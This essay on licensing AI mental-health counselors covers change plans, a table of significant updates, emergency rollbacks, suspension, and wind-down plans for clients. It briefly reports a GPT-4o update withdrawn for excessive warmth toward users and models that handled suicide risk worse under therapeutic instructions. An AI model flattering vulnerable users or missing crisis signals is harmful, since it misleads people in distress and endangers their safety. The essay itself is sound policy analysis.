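Change plans work best for an AI counselor when the changes are narrow. For example, a maker can state in advance that it will add crisis numbers for new states and describe how it will check them. A plan to "improve the model using client feedback" is too vague, because it would have covered the GPT-4o update. The plan should also require testing all the changes together in the finished version, since OpenAI's changes had each looked harmless separately.

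An annual test would still be worth keeping as a backstop, because a version of an AI counselor can become less safe even if it doesn't change. Teenagers invent new slang for self-harm, crisis services change their numbers, and an app first used by mildly anxious adults may attract people with more serious problems.

### Which changes are significant?

For an AI counselor, a change should count as significant if it could affect what the system tells clients, what it remembers about them, or when it involves a person. The amount of code involved is a poor guide. In K-Bench, adding instructions to act therapeutically made many models worse at handling risk, and those instructions might take a developer five minutes to write. A regulator could use categories like these:

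| Change | What the developer must do first |
|---|---|
| Layout, billing or spelling in menus | Nothing |
| New number for a crisis service | Call it, and confirm that the system gives it to the right clients |
| Filter threshold, within an approved range | Repeat the crisis tests and count false alarms as well as misses |
| New instructions or memory settings | Repeat all tests with simulated clients, then have clinicians read extra conversations for a month |
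| Retrained or different model | The same tests, then a new supervised period with a limited number of clients |
| New age group or a new problem, such as trauma | Apply for a wider license |

The tests should compare each new version with the last one that completed a supervised period, not only with the version just before it. Otherwise, if the rules let each update miss half a percentage point more suicidal statements than the one before, ten updates could raise the miss rate by five points without any of them failing the tests.

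A rule that requires testing before significant changes needs an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's instructions was significant, and requiring a week of tests first would have left the worse version running. A developer should be able to restore an approved version immediately, or make a temporary repair and test it over the next few days. It should also have to tell the regulator the same day, so that developers don't routinely use the exception to release updates.

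### Switching off an AI counselor

A regulator could suspend an AI counselor within hours, whereas California's counselor board takes 441 days to discipline a person. The company could have its hearing afterward. It would lose income in the meantime, but that seems fair when the same fault could reach thousands of clients. Revocation works less well for models that anyone can download. The license holder would have to close its app, but copies of the model on other people's computers would keep running.

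When a board revokes a human counselor's license, perhaps 30 clients need a new counselor. Revoking an AI counselor's license could cut off 100,000 people at once, including some who have told nobody else that they are suicidal.

People can also grieve for a chatbot. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend or partner. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed users of the companion app Soulmate when it closed in 2023 and found that some experienced the closure as a death.

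People may miss a counselor who was harming them, so grief over a chatbot's withdrawal doesn't prove that the withdrawal was wrong. Many of GPT-4o's admirers valued its warmth, but OpenAI had to withdraw an update in April 2025 because it had too much of a similar quality. Still, a sudden loss can be dangerous for someone in crisis, so how a chatbot is shut down also matters.

Counselors and psychologists already have rules for ending treatment. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics forbids counselors to abandon clients and requires them to help arrange further treatment when needed. Counselors must also prepare a plan for transferring clients and files in case they die, retire or become unable to work. The American Psychological Association's code directs psychologists to discuss the end of treatment with clients beforehand and suggest other providers where appropriate,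 unless the client or an insurer makes that impossible.

An AI counselor's license could require a similar plan from the first day. If the problem weren't urgent, the company would stop accepting new clients at once and give existing ones perhaps 60 days' notice. The AI could spend some of the remaining conversations on what had helped and where the client could go next. Clients would get a copy of their records to take to a therapist, and could have the company delete what it still held unless the law required keeping it.

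If the system is dangerous, 60 days is too long. The quickest remedy would usually be to restore an earlier approved version, as OpenAI did, so the license should require the company to keep one ready to run. If no version is safe, the company should replace the AI with a plain message that explains the closure and connects people with human staff.

Those staff should call the clients at highest risk first. If 1 percent of 100,000 clients had recently mentioned suicide, that would be 1,000 calls. At half an hour each, 20 counselors working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three days, and they could start with the people who had mentioned a plan. The counselors would need clients' phone numbers and permission to call, which the company should ask for at sign-up.

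Few companies keep 20 counselors free for an emergency, and one that has just lost its main product may not be able to hire them. Before issuing the license, the regulator could require the company to sign a contract with a crisis service or a large clinic and to set aside the money for those calls where creditors can't reach it if the company goes bankrupt.
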